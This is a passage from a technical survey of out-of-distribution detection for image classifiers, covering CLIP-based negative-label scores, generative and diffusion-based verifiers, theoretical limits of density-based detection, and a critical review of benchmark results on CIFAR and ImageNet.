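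where $\tau$ is a temperature. The first term asks which caption in the batch belongs to the image, and the second asks which image belongs to the caption. The other captions and images in the batch serve as the mismatched examples. With enough data and large batches, the ideal value of $\text{sim}(x,t)/\tau$ is again $\log p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))$, apart from a constant.

The optimum has the same form, but the training data are far broader. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which presumably include many elephants, rarely captioned "a horse". An elephant labelled "horse" is therefore a familiar image with a wrong label, which is the case that pair training covers. This explains much of the appeal of image-text models for OOD detection, and *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes them as superior to methods that use images alone. "OOD" here therefore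 refers to classes outside the chosen label list, not to images unlike anything in the model's training.

The standard method, maximum concept matching (MCM), compares an image with the names of all the known labels and needs no training images from the known classes. One version uses the highest similarity as the score. Another first applies a softmax to the similarities, which again forces a choice among the known labels. Suppose the only known labels are "horse" and "giraffe", and an image of an elephant has similarities of 0.20 with "horse" and 0.16 with "giraffe". At a temperature of 0.01, softmax gives "horse" 98.2%, the same false confidence as an ordinary classifier.

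Sekeh and Wisell analyse the version without softmax. They define a gap as the average best similarity of in-distribution images minus that of OOD images. A large gap guarantees good detection at a suitable threshold. When the gap is small, they can't guarantee that a threshold that keeps the in-distribution images will reject many more OOD ones. They also prove that adding label names, as when a system learns new classes over time, never lowers the false positive rate on earlier OOD data at a fixed threshold, because adding similarities to a list can't lower its maximum.

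### Adding labels that should not fit

Extra labels help if they represent the unknown. NegLabel, a method from 2024, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large English lexicon, and keeps the 15% least similar to the known labels. With $K$ known labels $y_i$ and $M$ of these negative labels $\tilde{y}_j$, its score is

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\text{sim}(x,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\text{sim}(x,y_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\text{sim}(x,\tilde{y}_j)/\tau}}$$

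with $\tau = 0.01$. If "elephant" is among the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.30, the score of the elephant above drops below 0.0001. But the selection rule favours words that are remote from the known labels, so it may leave "elephant" out for being too close to "horse". Near-OOD images could then lack a negative label that fits them.

Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, examine the opposite error, in which a negative label fits a familiar image. They found three causes in CSP, an improved version of NegLabel:

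- Some negative labels are subcategories of known ones. A daisy had a similarity of 0.319 with "daisy" but 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy". These two labels alone would give it a score of about 0.05, when the threshold in one of their examples was 0.91.
- Proper nouns attract typical scenes. A beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach", although the photograph was taken elsewhere.
- An image can fit several labels at once, such as a bee on a flower called a tickseed sunflower.

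NegRefine uses a large language model to check each negative label, and removes the label if it is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten known labels most similar to it. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of the list.

For images that fit several labels, NegRefine joins a known and a negative label into one text. The bee photograph had a similarity of 0.302 with "bee" and 0.319 with "tickseed sunflower", but 0.344 with "bee and tickseed sunflower". The rise suggests that there really is a bee in the picture. NegRefine compares the joint text $t_{i,j}$ with the negative label alone, for the five best labels of each type, and adds the result to the earlier score:

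$$S(x) = S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) + 2 \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{\text{sim}(x,t_{i,j})/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(x,t_{i,j})/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(x,\tilde{y}_j)/\tau}}$$

With ImageNet's classes as the known labels, Ansari and colleagues report these averages over four OOD datasets:

| Method | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| NegLabel | 89.3% | 35.1% |
| CSP | 90.0% | 34.5% |
| NegRefine | 91.8% | 30.1% |

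The averages cover a wide range of results. NegRefine accepted 1.5% of OOD images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but 62% of those from NINCO, a set whose compilers checked by hand that no image belongs to an ImageNet class. Researchers are still studying how to choose negative labels, for instance in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026).

Like C2AE, these scores all test whether an image fits any of the known labels, so an image of a horse passes even if the base classifier labels it "giraffe". To check the prediction itself, one could keep only the predicted label in the numerator of the NegLabel score and move the other known labels to the denominator. The horse labelled "giraffe" would then score low. CLIPN, another method that Ansari and colleagues compare, adds a second text network for statements such as "not containing a horse", so a verifier could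 instead test whether the predicted label or its negation fits the image better.

Multimodal large language models, which take images and answer in words, would allow a more direct check. If the predicted label is "giraffe", one could ask the model whether the picture shows a giraffe and use the probability of "yes" as the consistency score. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) applies such a model to OOD detection. These models also receive inputs unlike their training data, even though that data is broad, and *OODBench* (2026) is a benchmark of how well they perform on such inputs.

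## What the mathematics does and does not guarantee

### Splitting the score into confidence and density

A generative verifier computes $\log p(x \mid \hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the base classifier's prediction. The joint density of an input and a label factors in two ways:

$$p(x \mid \hat{y})\,p(\hat{y}) = p(\hat{y} \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(x \mid \hat{y}) = \log p(\hat{y} \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(\hat{y})$$

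So the score is a log confidence plus a log density, with a correction for how common the class is. When all classes are equally common, the correction is the same for every input. In the example with two bell curves, the parts are:

| Input and label | Log confidence | Log density | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, "right" | 0.00 | −1.61 | +0.69 | −0.92 |
| 2, "left" | −8.00 | −1.61 | +0.69 | −8.92 |
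| 0.1, "right" | −0.51 | −2.90 | +0.69 | −2.72 |
| 20, "right" | 0.00 | −163.61 | +0.69 | −162.92 |

The confidence in this formula is the probability implied by the verifier's own model of the data, not the base classifier's softmax output, so it can be low even when the softmax probability is close to 1.

If both models prefer the same label, however, the confidence hardly matters. With ten equally common classes, the preferred label has a probability of at least 0.1, so its logarithm lies between −2.3 and 0. The log density of an image can vary by hundreds or thousands. A generative verifier that agrees with the classifier is therefore almost purely a density detector, with all the faults of density estimates. (An ideal pair verifier has the opposite limitation, since its score leaves out $\log p(x)$ altogether.)

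### The best possible rejection rule

If one knew the in-distribution density $p_I$ and the OOD density $p_O$, what would be the best way to combine confidence and density? Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that an optimal rule rejects an input when the score

$$s(x) = r(x) + \mu\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

exceeds a threshold. Here $r(x)$ is the expected loss from the classifier's prediction if the input is in-distribution. If every error costs 1, this is $1 - p_I(\hat{y} \mid x)$. The constant $\mu$ depends on the costs and on how common OOD inputs are. Franc and colleagues get the same form whether they minimize total cost or minimize errors subject to limits on the true and false positive rates, or on precision and recall.

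Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label or for any label on an OOD input, 0.2 for rejecting an in-distribution input, and 0 for rejecting an OOD input. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, then $\mu = \pi/(1-\pi)$ and the threshold is 0.2. Let 10% of inputs be OOD, spread evenly between −25 and 25, and let the rest come from the two bell curves. The rule accepts the input at 2, which scores 0.01. It rejects the input at 0.1, which scores 0.44, and the input at 20, which scores many orders of magnitude higher. Earlier, a threshold on confidence accepted the input at 20, and a threshold on $p(x \mid \hat{y})$ accepted the input at 0.1.

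A generative verifier combines the same ingredients differently. It multiplies confidence by density, so a high density can make up for low confidence, which is how the input at 0.1 passed. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyse a score that limits this effect. They consider a classifier with an additional class for OOD inputs and use the highest probability among the known classes as the score. For an ideal classifier, this equals

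$$p(\text{in} \mid x)\,\max_k p(k \mid x, \text{in})$$

Since $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ can't exceed 1, an input cannot score well by being extremely familiar if its label is doubtful.

The verifier also uses the density $p_I(x)$ where the optimal rule uses a ratio of densities. The two rank inputs the same way only if the out-of-distribution density $p_O(x)$ is constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that thresholding a density is equivalent to telling in-distribution inputs from uniform noise, which is little help when the detector must tell a horse from an elephant.

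By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the density ratio is the best score for separating in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. The ratio does not depend on the label, so an ideal detector with only that task could ignore the classifier's prediction. The optimal rule uses the label only to find errors on in-distribution inputs. In practice, nobody knows $p_O$, so detectors must rely on an imperfect estimate of the ratio, and the label can help OOD detection only by improving that estimate.

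On synthetic data, Franc and colleagues required each rule to accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the density ratio alone, the classifier was wrong on 15.7% of the accepted in-distribution inputs. Combining the ratio with the expected loss reduced this to 13.3%, while the expected loss alone could not meet both requirements.

### The theorem behind Deep Verifier Networks

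Che and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, their score equals the true density. Let $p_d$ be the distribution of the data, and let $q$ describe the codes that the encoder produces from the data.

1. The code $z$ is independent of the label $y$.
2. The decoder is perfect. For every code and label, its output distribution $p(x \mid z, y)$ equals $q(x \mid z, y)$, the actual distribution of images with that code and label.

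Then averaging the decoder's density over all codes gives the density of the image given its label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z)}\big[p(x \mid z, y)\big] = p_d(x \mid y)$$

The proof takes one line:

$$\int q(z)\,q(x \mid z,y)\,dz = \int q(z \mid y)\,q(x \mid z,y)\,dz = \int q(x,z \mid y)\,dz = p_d(x \mid y)$$

If $z$ and $y$ are independent, $q(z \mid y)$ can replace $q(z)$. Otherwise, the average for "horse" would include codes that only giraffes produce, which the decoder would never have trained on with the label "horse".

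The assumption of a perfect decoder hides most of the difficulty. Che and colleagues point out that the result holds even if the encoder maps every image to zero, but a perfect decoder would then have to output $p_d(x \mid y)$ by itself, which is what the verifier is supposed to estimate. A more informative code makes the decoder's task easier, but a decoder that adds fixed-variance noise to a predicted image can be perfect only if real images scatter around its predictions in exactly that way.

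The theorem also gives no bound on the error when its assumptions hold only approximately, which is always the case for a finite network. This matters most for unfamiliar inputs. The true density of an elephant given "horse" is practically zero, but the training set contains no elephants, so the loss never directly measures how well the network scores them.

Even a nearly perfect model can fail. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with an artificial example that has two equally common classes:

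- Class 0 lies mostly in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, with a small share $\lambda_1$ inside the ball.
- Class 1 lies mostly between radius 2 and radius 3, with a much smaller share $\lambda_2$ inside the ball.

An input inside the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model describes class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and its shell. In high dimensions nearly all of that volume is in the shell, so the model assigns class 0 almost no density inside the ball and labels inputs there as class 1.

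In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with a shell 0.01 thick, $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.000001$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the data is only about 0.01 in one direction and less in the other. Yet nearly half of all inputs are within 0.01 of the ball. If an attacker moves one of them inside, the model confidently assigns it to class 1. The altered input's density given class 1 is higher than the original's density given class 0, so any threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered input. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that images have this geometry.

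### An unfamiliar image that the decoder rebuilds well

Che and colleagues' informal argument, that an unfamiliar input gets either an improbable code or a bad reconstruction, is meant to cover this gap.

However, the score adds the effects of the two outcomes together, so it does not test for each separately. For a standard normal code of 128 numbers, the log density of ordinary codes has a standard deviation of 8. An OOD code stands out only if its log density is well outside the usual range, and even then an unusually accurate reconstruction can offset the effect on the score.

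The argument also fails if the decoder reconstructs an OOD image well from a typical code. A decoder that has learned to produce varied, detailed images can also produce simple ones. In *Learning by Erasing*, Xing, Feng and colleagues report that their variational autoencoder, trained on CIFAR-10, reconstructed house numbers with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6% of the brightness range. A model trained on house numbers reconstructed CIFAR-10 images at only 10 decibels, an error of about 32%.

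Their autoencoder does not use labels, so it is not a direct test of Deep Verifier Networks. The label "plane" would prevent this problem only if it stopped the decoder from drawing plain backgrounds and thick strokes, both of which appear in photographs of planes.

Near-OOD inputs are hard to detect even with a decoder that draws only horses. The decoder may reconstruct a donkey labelled "horse" as a horse with the same pose and colour, and the donkey may differ less from this reconstruction than many real horses differ from theirs.

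### Why unfamiliar images can have high likelihoods

Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign much higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode new images, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood. It needed 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for house numbers, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. Images of a single constant colour needed the fewest bits, at 0.59 per value. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

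Conditioning on a label cannot remove an advantage of this size. If a conditional model also assigns house numbers too high a density $p(x)$, at least one label must give a score $p(x \mid y)$ at least as high as $p(x)$, because $p(x)$ is an average of the scores for all the labels. A house number therefore passes whenever the base classifier chooses such a label.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the variance of the pixels. They approximate the log density by a quadratic around the average image $x_0$. If the training data and the OOD data have the same average, the difference in their mean log likelihoods is roughly

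$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{OOD}} - \Sigma_{\text{train}})\big\}$$

where the $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so OOD data that vary less than the training data get a higher likelihood. For instance, if a model fits a standard normal distribution to 3,072 independent values, inputs with a variance of 0.8 score about 307 points higher on average than the training data.

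House numbers have nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in every colour channel. For a restricted type of Glow, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, whatever the model's parameters are. This explanation also fits the same paper's finding that moving an image's pixels towards grey raises its likelihood.

One might also reject inputs whose likelihood is too *high*. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether the average likelihood of a batch is close to the value expected for training data. This test fails when the likelihoods of training-like and out-of-distribution data overlap. Under a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were closer to the expected value than those of new faces. The overlap was smaller for PixelCNN and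 the variational autoencoder, so the test's success depends on the model as well as the data.

A density model that fits the in-distribution data better does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better. Li and colleagues, who trained the classifier that could not separate cats from dogs, give an example with in-distribution inputs from a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model, centred at 0, reaches an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also assigns low density to in-distribution inputs far to the left. A very inaccurate model centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they are and reaches 92.1%, the best possible. In an experiment on ImageNet features, they gradually replaced the fitted covariances of a density model with the identity matrix. OOD detection steadily improved even though the model fit the in-distribution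 data less well.

The label's small effect on the likelihood is a separate problem, and Fetaya and colleagues tested its cause by putting CIFAR-10 images behind MNIST digits. The backgrounds added a great deal of variation unrelated to the class, but the model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy. On plain MNIST, blends of two digits from different classes had correctly received lower likelihoods than real images. With the photographic backgrounds, the blends became more likely than real images, just as on CIFAR-10. The failure therefore depends on how much of the variation in an image is unrelated to its label, and high accuracy does not prevent it.

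### How far removing class information from the code helps

Che and colleagues reply that their autoencoder avoids the problems of flows because it removes class information from the code. This answers the objection about labels well, since a wrong label should then make the reconstruction worse.

The reply is much weaker for OOD inputs. The penalty removes only information that helps to identify one of the known classes, so the code may keep everything the decoder needs to rebuild an unfamiliar object. The loss does not require images of house numbers to have a low density under all ten CIFAR-10 labels.

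Detection on that pair got much worse without the penalty, so the penalty has some effect. But removing information from the code can make any image harder to reconstruct, and reconstruction may worsen more for OOD images. The improvement from the penalty alone does not show that the verifier detected a mismatch between image and label.

### Features that training without labels discards

If an ideal OOD detector can ignore the predicted label, it may seem that a detector could also train without labels. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that some detectors of this kind must fail. Suppose an input has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a network learns a task that depends only on $x_1$. If the network compresses its input as far as the task allows, its features $z$ satisfy

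$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

meaning that they contain no information about $x_2$. If the class labels depend only on $x_2$, no detector that uses these features can tell known classes from unknown ones. They call this *label blindness*. Choosing different classes for training doesn't help, since selecting inputs by $x_2$ provides no information about $x_1$.

For example, a network might learn to match two altered copies of the same face photograph. Face shape and hair are enough for that, so the network can discard the expression. If it does, it will fail to detect an unknown expression on a familiar kind of face.

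Yang and colleagues tested this by holding out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD, which they call *adjacent* OOD detection. The figures are AUROCs:

| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labels, maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Features learned by matching altered copies, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
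| Diffusion model that fills in hidden squares | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, best version for cars and food | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

CLIPN needs no labelled images from these datasets, but the captions in its training data often include the names of car models and dishes. The captions rarely describe facial expressions with words such as "angry", and CLIPN scored below chance on facial expressions. The theorem does not cover CLIPN, because captions are a kind of label.

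The theorem assumes complete compression and independent features, and real networks satisfy neither condition exactly. Features learned without labels did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where classes look more different. But the table helps explain why labels are useful even though the ideal density ratio doesn't contain them. Labels show which differences between images count as differences in class.

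### Features that training on labels discards

Training on labels can also cause a network to discard features that would help detect out-of-distribution inputs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider training sets from a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Every training image shows tissue, so knowing that an image shows tissue does not help to classify it. They prove that, under the same assumption of full compression, a classifier's features contain no information about the domain, so the classifier may treat a handwritten digit as tissue.

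At a 95% true positive rate, a network fine-tuned on some of the colon classes and scored by maximum softmax probability accepted 38% of handwritten digits and an average of 53% of out-of-domain images. On satellite images, it accepted 50% of images from other domains but only 41% from unknown satellite classes, although images from other domains are supposedly easier to reject.

Their remedy is a filter that runs before the usual detector. It measures the distance to the nearest training images in the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide range of pictures, and its threshold accepts 99% of the training images. These are the average false positive rates over ten datasets:

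| Detector | Unknown classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, classifier features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Filter, then classifier features | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The filter worked poorly on an eleventh dataset, of rocks, where unusual training images such as a marble countertop pushed the threshold too high.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information in the features directly, but their results suggest that much of it can survive. With the same classifier on kidney tissue, maximum softmax probability accepted 77% of images from other domains, while Mahalanobis distance accepted only 4%. The features evidently still contained information that separated the domains, but the softmax score did not make use of it.

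Finding the useful features is hard without OOD examples. Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that best distinguished a given OOD dataset, which raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The features also lacked some of the necessary information, since even a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD features could not separate the two completely. With the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on unknown classes that resemble ImageNet's.

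Training encourages a pair verifier, like a classifier, to discard information about the domain, because a property that all the training images share does not help distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones. A generative verifier that models pixels does have to account for the domain, but it also has to account for everything else in the image, so much of its score depends on backgrounds, textures and other details unrelated to the label.

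## Benchmark comparisons with confidence-based detectors

Verifiers have no mathematically guaranteed advantage, so the evidence for them comes largely from benchmarks. On small images, the main verifiers matched or beat almost every detector their designers compared them with. The margins range from a fraction of a point of AUROC to more than 50 points in the share of OOD images rejected. Much of that variation comes from the choice of comparison detectors, base classifiers and test images. On ImageNet, DiffGuard used alone performed worse than nearest neighbours.

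### Far-OOD tests on small images

Che and colleagues compared Deep Verifier Networks with ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. The out-of-distribution images came from another of these datasets, from Tiny ImageNet, or from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

ODIN and Mahalanobis distance have settings to tune, and the comparison covers two ways of doing it. One uses 1,000 images from each pair of in-distribution and OOD datasets. The other uses adversarial examples instead, so the rivals get no preview of the OOD data. The verifier's threshold depends only on in-distribution images. These are the shares of OOD images that each method rejected when 95% of in-distribution images passed, with ResNet classifiers:

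| In-distribution and OOD data | Tuning of rivals | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Deep Verifier Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | OOD images | 86.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Adversarial examples | 40.3% | 75.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | OOD images | 62.7% | 91.9% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | Adversarial examples | 12.2% | 41.9% | 86.2% |
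| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | OOD images | 49.2% | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial examples | 33.5% | 70.3% | 94.6% |

On CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, the verifier leads Mahalanobis distance by 6 points when the rival's tuning includes OOD images and by 24 when it does not. The second figure is closer to real use. In AUROC the gap is much smaller. With OOD tuning, the verifier reached 98.5% and Mahalanobis distance 98.2%. (ODIN ran on a different network, a wide ResNet, so its column is not strictly comparable with the other two.)

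If the verifier uses neither OOD images nor adversarial examples, its scores in the last column of the table should be the same under both ways of tuning the competing detectors. But on CIFAR-100 against house numbers, its score falls from 98.5% to 86.2%. Either another setting of the verifier changed between the two tests, or its results vary greatly from run to run.

Some of the verifier's figures also contradict one another. Che and colleagues report a "verification accuracy" that does not depend on the threshold, presumably the best accuracy any threshold can reach. The test of CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet uses 10,000 images from each dataset. A threshold that passes 95% of the CIFAR-100 images and rejects 97.2% of the Tiny ImageNet images is therefore right 96.1% of the time, but the reported verification accuracy is 94.3%.

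The opposite problem occurs with a DenseNet, another type of network, on CIFAR-100 against LSUN. The reported accuracy of 99.9% is possible only if the verifier rejects at least 99.8% of the OOD images, but the reported rejection rate is 93.7%. The figures for ODIN and Mahalanobis distance in the same rows pass both checks. The verifier may well perform better than these methods, but the exact margins deserve little weight.

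A detector can also reject a test photograph because of how it was resized, regardless of what it shows. Tiny ImageNet and LSUN photographs are larger than CIFAR images, so the tests use copies shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. If the software drops pixels without smoothing the picture first, edges become jagged and fine textures turn into speckle. A verifier that models pixels could easily reject such copies, since a decoder trained on smoother images would reconstruct the speckle badly. House-number images need no shrinking, but they look so unlike CIFAR photographs that a detector can reject them without checking the label.

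### Near-OOD tests on CIFAR-10

Telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is a harder test, because the two datasets have different classes but look much alike. MoodCat and DiffGuard both scored an AUROC of 89.9% on it, but their leads over the energy score differed widely. Yang and colleagues, who designed MoodCat, measured 79.7% for energy, which puts MoodCat 10.2 points ahead. Gao and colleagues, who designed DiffGuard, measured 86.2% for energy, so DiffGuard's lead is only 3.7 points.

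The MoodCat and DiffGuard tests both use a ResNet18, a fairly small network, as the base classifier, but they take their data from different benchmarks. The MoodCat tests use SC-OOD, whose compilers filtered each OOD dataset so that only images with a different meaning from the known classes count as OOD. The DiffGuard tests use OpenOOD, which supplies standard datasets, image processing and trained classifiers.

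The filtering probably explains little of the difference when CIFAR-100 is the OOD dataset. In the SC-OOD tests, the classifier's accuracy is 95.0% with most OOD datasets but 92.5% with Tiny ImageNet, presumably because the benchmark moves pictures of known classes to the in-distribution side. Accuracy stays at 95.0% with CIFAR-100, so the in-distribution images are probably unchanged there.

The trained weights are therefore the most likely cause. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can still produce logits of very different sizes on unfamiliar images, and energy depends directly on those sizes. A later comparison on OpenOOD data supports the higher figure. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged results from three separately trained ResNet18 networks and found an AUROC of 87.6% for energy over CIFAR-100 and Tiny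 ImageNet together, compared with Gao and colleagues' 87.4% for the same two datasets.

A weak classifier handicaps a confidence-based detector more than a verifier, which needs only the predicted label. MoodCat's average lead over six OOD datasets may therefore be too large as well:

| CIFAR-10 against | ODIN | Energy | MoodCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 83.3% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 79.7% | 89.9% |
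| Tiny ImageNet | 79.7% | 81.7% | 90.6% |
| Textures | 84.1% | 80.7% | 94.2% |
| LSUN | 84.6% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| Places365 | 82.0% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean AUROC | 82.0% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

MoodCat's scores vary less across datasets, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its reliance on meaning instead of low-level features. Its advantage almost disappears on house numbers, where it accepted 37.7% of OOD images at a 95% true positive rate, compared with 30.6% for the energy-based detector.

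ODIN's reported scores differ considerably between papers. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, ODIN scored 96.7% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 94.0% against Tiny ImageNet. Here it scores 83.3% and 79.7%. Resizing and filtering might explain the drop on Tiny ImageNet but can hardly explain the drop on house numbers, which need neither. Differences in the classifier and in ODIN's tuning must account for much of the gap.

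DiffGuard faced stronger rivals than energy. These are average AUROCs over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 87.3% |
| Energy | 87.4% |
| ViM | 88.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% |
| Deep ensemble (several classifiers combined) | 90.6% |
| DiffNB (reconstruction with the same diffusion model) | 90.8% |
| DiffGuard | 90.9% |

DiffGuard leads nearest neighbours by 0.3 points and DiffNB by only 0.1. In Wang and Xiao's tests on these two datasets, the score of maximum softmax probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points across training runs, so a 0.3-point gap could come from the training run alone. Energy and maximum logit had slightly lower false positive rates than DiffGuard, at 48.1% and 48.7% against 49.1%.

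### CIFAR-100 and open-set tests

MoodCat did well on CIFAR-100, where the larger number of classes usually makes detection harder. Its mean AUROC over six OOD datasets was 87.5%, or 89.3% when it also trained on unlabelled images from Tiny ImageNet. Three other methods that trained on Tiny ImageNet reached 74.8% to 79.6%.

Those three methods change the classifier, which on average classified only 67% to 70% of in-distribution images correctly. The classifier that MoodCat checked got 75.5% right. This higher accuracy is a benefit of using a separate verifier, but it also means that the methods were not working with equally good classifiers. Tiny ImageNet is also one of the six test datasets, so the out-of-distribution images in that part of the test were not entirely new.

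Yang and colleagues also compared MoodCat with C2AE, the decoder that trains on wrong labels. They followed the usual open-set procedure, with six known CIFAR-10 classes and four unknown ones. MoodCat reached an AUROC of 89.5% and C2AE 71.1%. With four known classes from CIFAR-10 and ten unknown ones from CIFAR-100, the figures were 89.4% and 81.0%. The best earlier method, which models the classes in a latent space, scored 83.5% on the first test and 88.8% on the second, so MoodCat's lead over it was 6.0 percentage points on the first split but only 0.6 on the second.

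### ImageNet

DiffGuard is the only one of these verifiers that its designers tested on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues used a ResNet50 as the base classifier and four OOD datasets: Species, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. DiffGuard's average AUROC was 76.6% with classifier guidance and 71.0% with classifier-free guidance, both below nearest neighbours (80.8%) and ViM (79.9%).

DiffGuard did beat energy and maximum logit, but this is entirely due to ImageNet-O. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, explain how its compilers chose the images: they looked for pictures of unknown classes that a ResNet50 confidently assigned to a known one. The dataset thus consists of failures of confidence, collected with the same type of network that Gao and colleagues used. Energy scored 41.9% on it, worse than chance. Leaving ImageNet-O out changes the order of the methods:

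| Method | Average of all four datasets | Average without ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| Maximum logit | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| ViM | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| DiffGuard | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| DiffGuard with nearest neighbours | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| DiffGuard with maximum logit | 81.4% | 86.6% |

On the other three datasets, DiffGuard used on its own comes last. On ImageNet-O, nearest neighbours reached 75.4% and DiffGuard 65.2%, so a distance between features caught confident mistakes better than the regenerated picture did, even though a verifier is meant to catch such mistakes.

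DiffGuard's results are more encouraging when it is combined with a low-compute detector. The combination uses the low-compute detector when that detector's confidence is high and DiffGuard for the hard cases. Adding DiffGuard improved every detector that Gao and colleagues tried, with or without ImageNet-O, which suggests that the regenerated image adds information missing from the classifier's outputs. However, they did not combine two low-compute detectors with each other, so the results do not show that the gain requires a verifier.

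Gao and colleagues also write that DiffGuard outperforms all the baselines on Species, a dataset on which every method does poorly. In their results, this is true only when DiffGuard is combined with nearest neighbours, a combination that scored 77.8%. DiffGuard alone scored 73.2%, below the 76.4% for nearest neighbours alone.

Better classifiers have since improved detection more than any of these additions. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a much larger network, and reported the best result for each dataset. The AUROCs were 88.4% on Species, 99.8% on iNaturalist, 98.8% on OpenImage-O and 95.8% on ImageNet-O, an average of 95.7%. Choosing the best detector after the test inflates that average. EVA02-L was also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, from which ImageNet-O takes its images, so it had probably already learned to label many of the "unknown" classes. Even so,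 a verifier that adds two points to a ResNet50 may add much less to a classifier like EVA02-L.

### Which images count as unknown

Benchmarks can also mislabel in-distribution images as OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that many of the popular OOD datasets for ImageNet contain pictures of ImageNet classes. If a picture in an OOD dataset shows a horse, a verifier should accept it with the label "horse", but this counts as an error on the benchmark.

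The in-distribution data has the reverse problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 655 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set show something outside the thousand classes. Rejecting them is correct, but the usual test counts it as a false alarm. The standard threshold rejects 5% of the validation images, and the 655 make up 1.3%, so they would account for about a quarter of a perfect detector's rejections.

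Whether an unfamiliar subclass is OOD depends on how specific the labels are. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, tested this with ImageNet's dog breeds. They trained one network with 100 breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other classes, and another with the 100 breeds as separate classes. When both networks were shown 26 new breeds, 15 detectors scored between 50% and 53%, essentially chance, with the merged class and between 59% and 77% with separate breeds.

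The first result is a failure only if the detector is meant to reject new breeds. "Dog" is a correct label for a husky whether or not any huskies appeared in training, so a verifier that works as intended should accept the pair. Long and colleagues therefore argue that an unseen breed is a reasonable OOD class for ImageNet, whose labels distinguish many breeds, but not for CIFAR-10, which labels every breed "dog".

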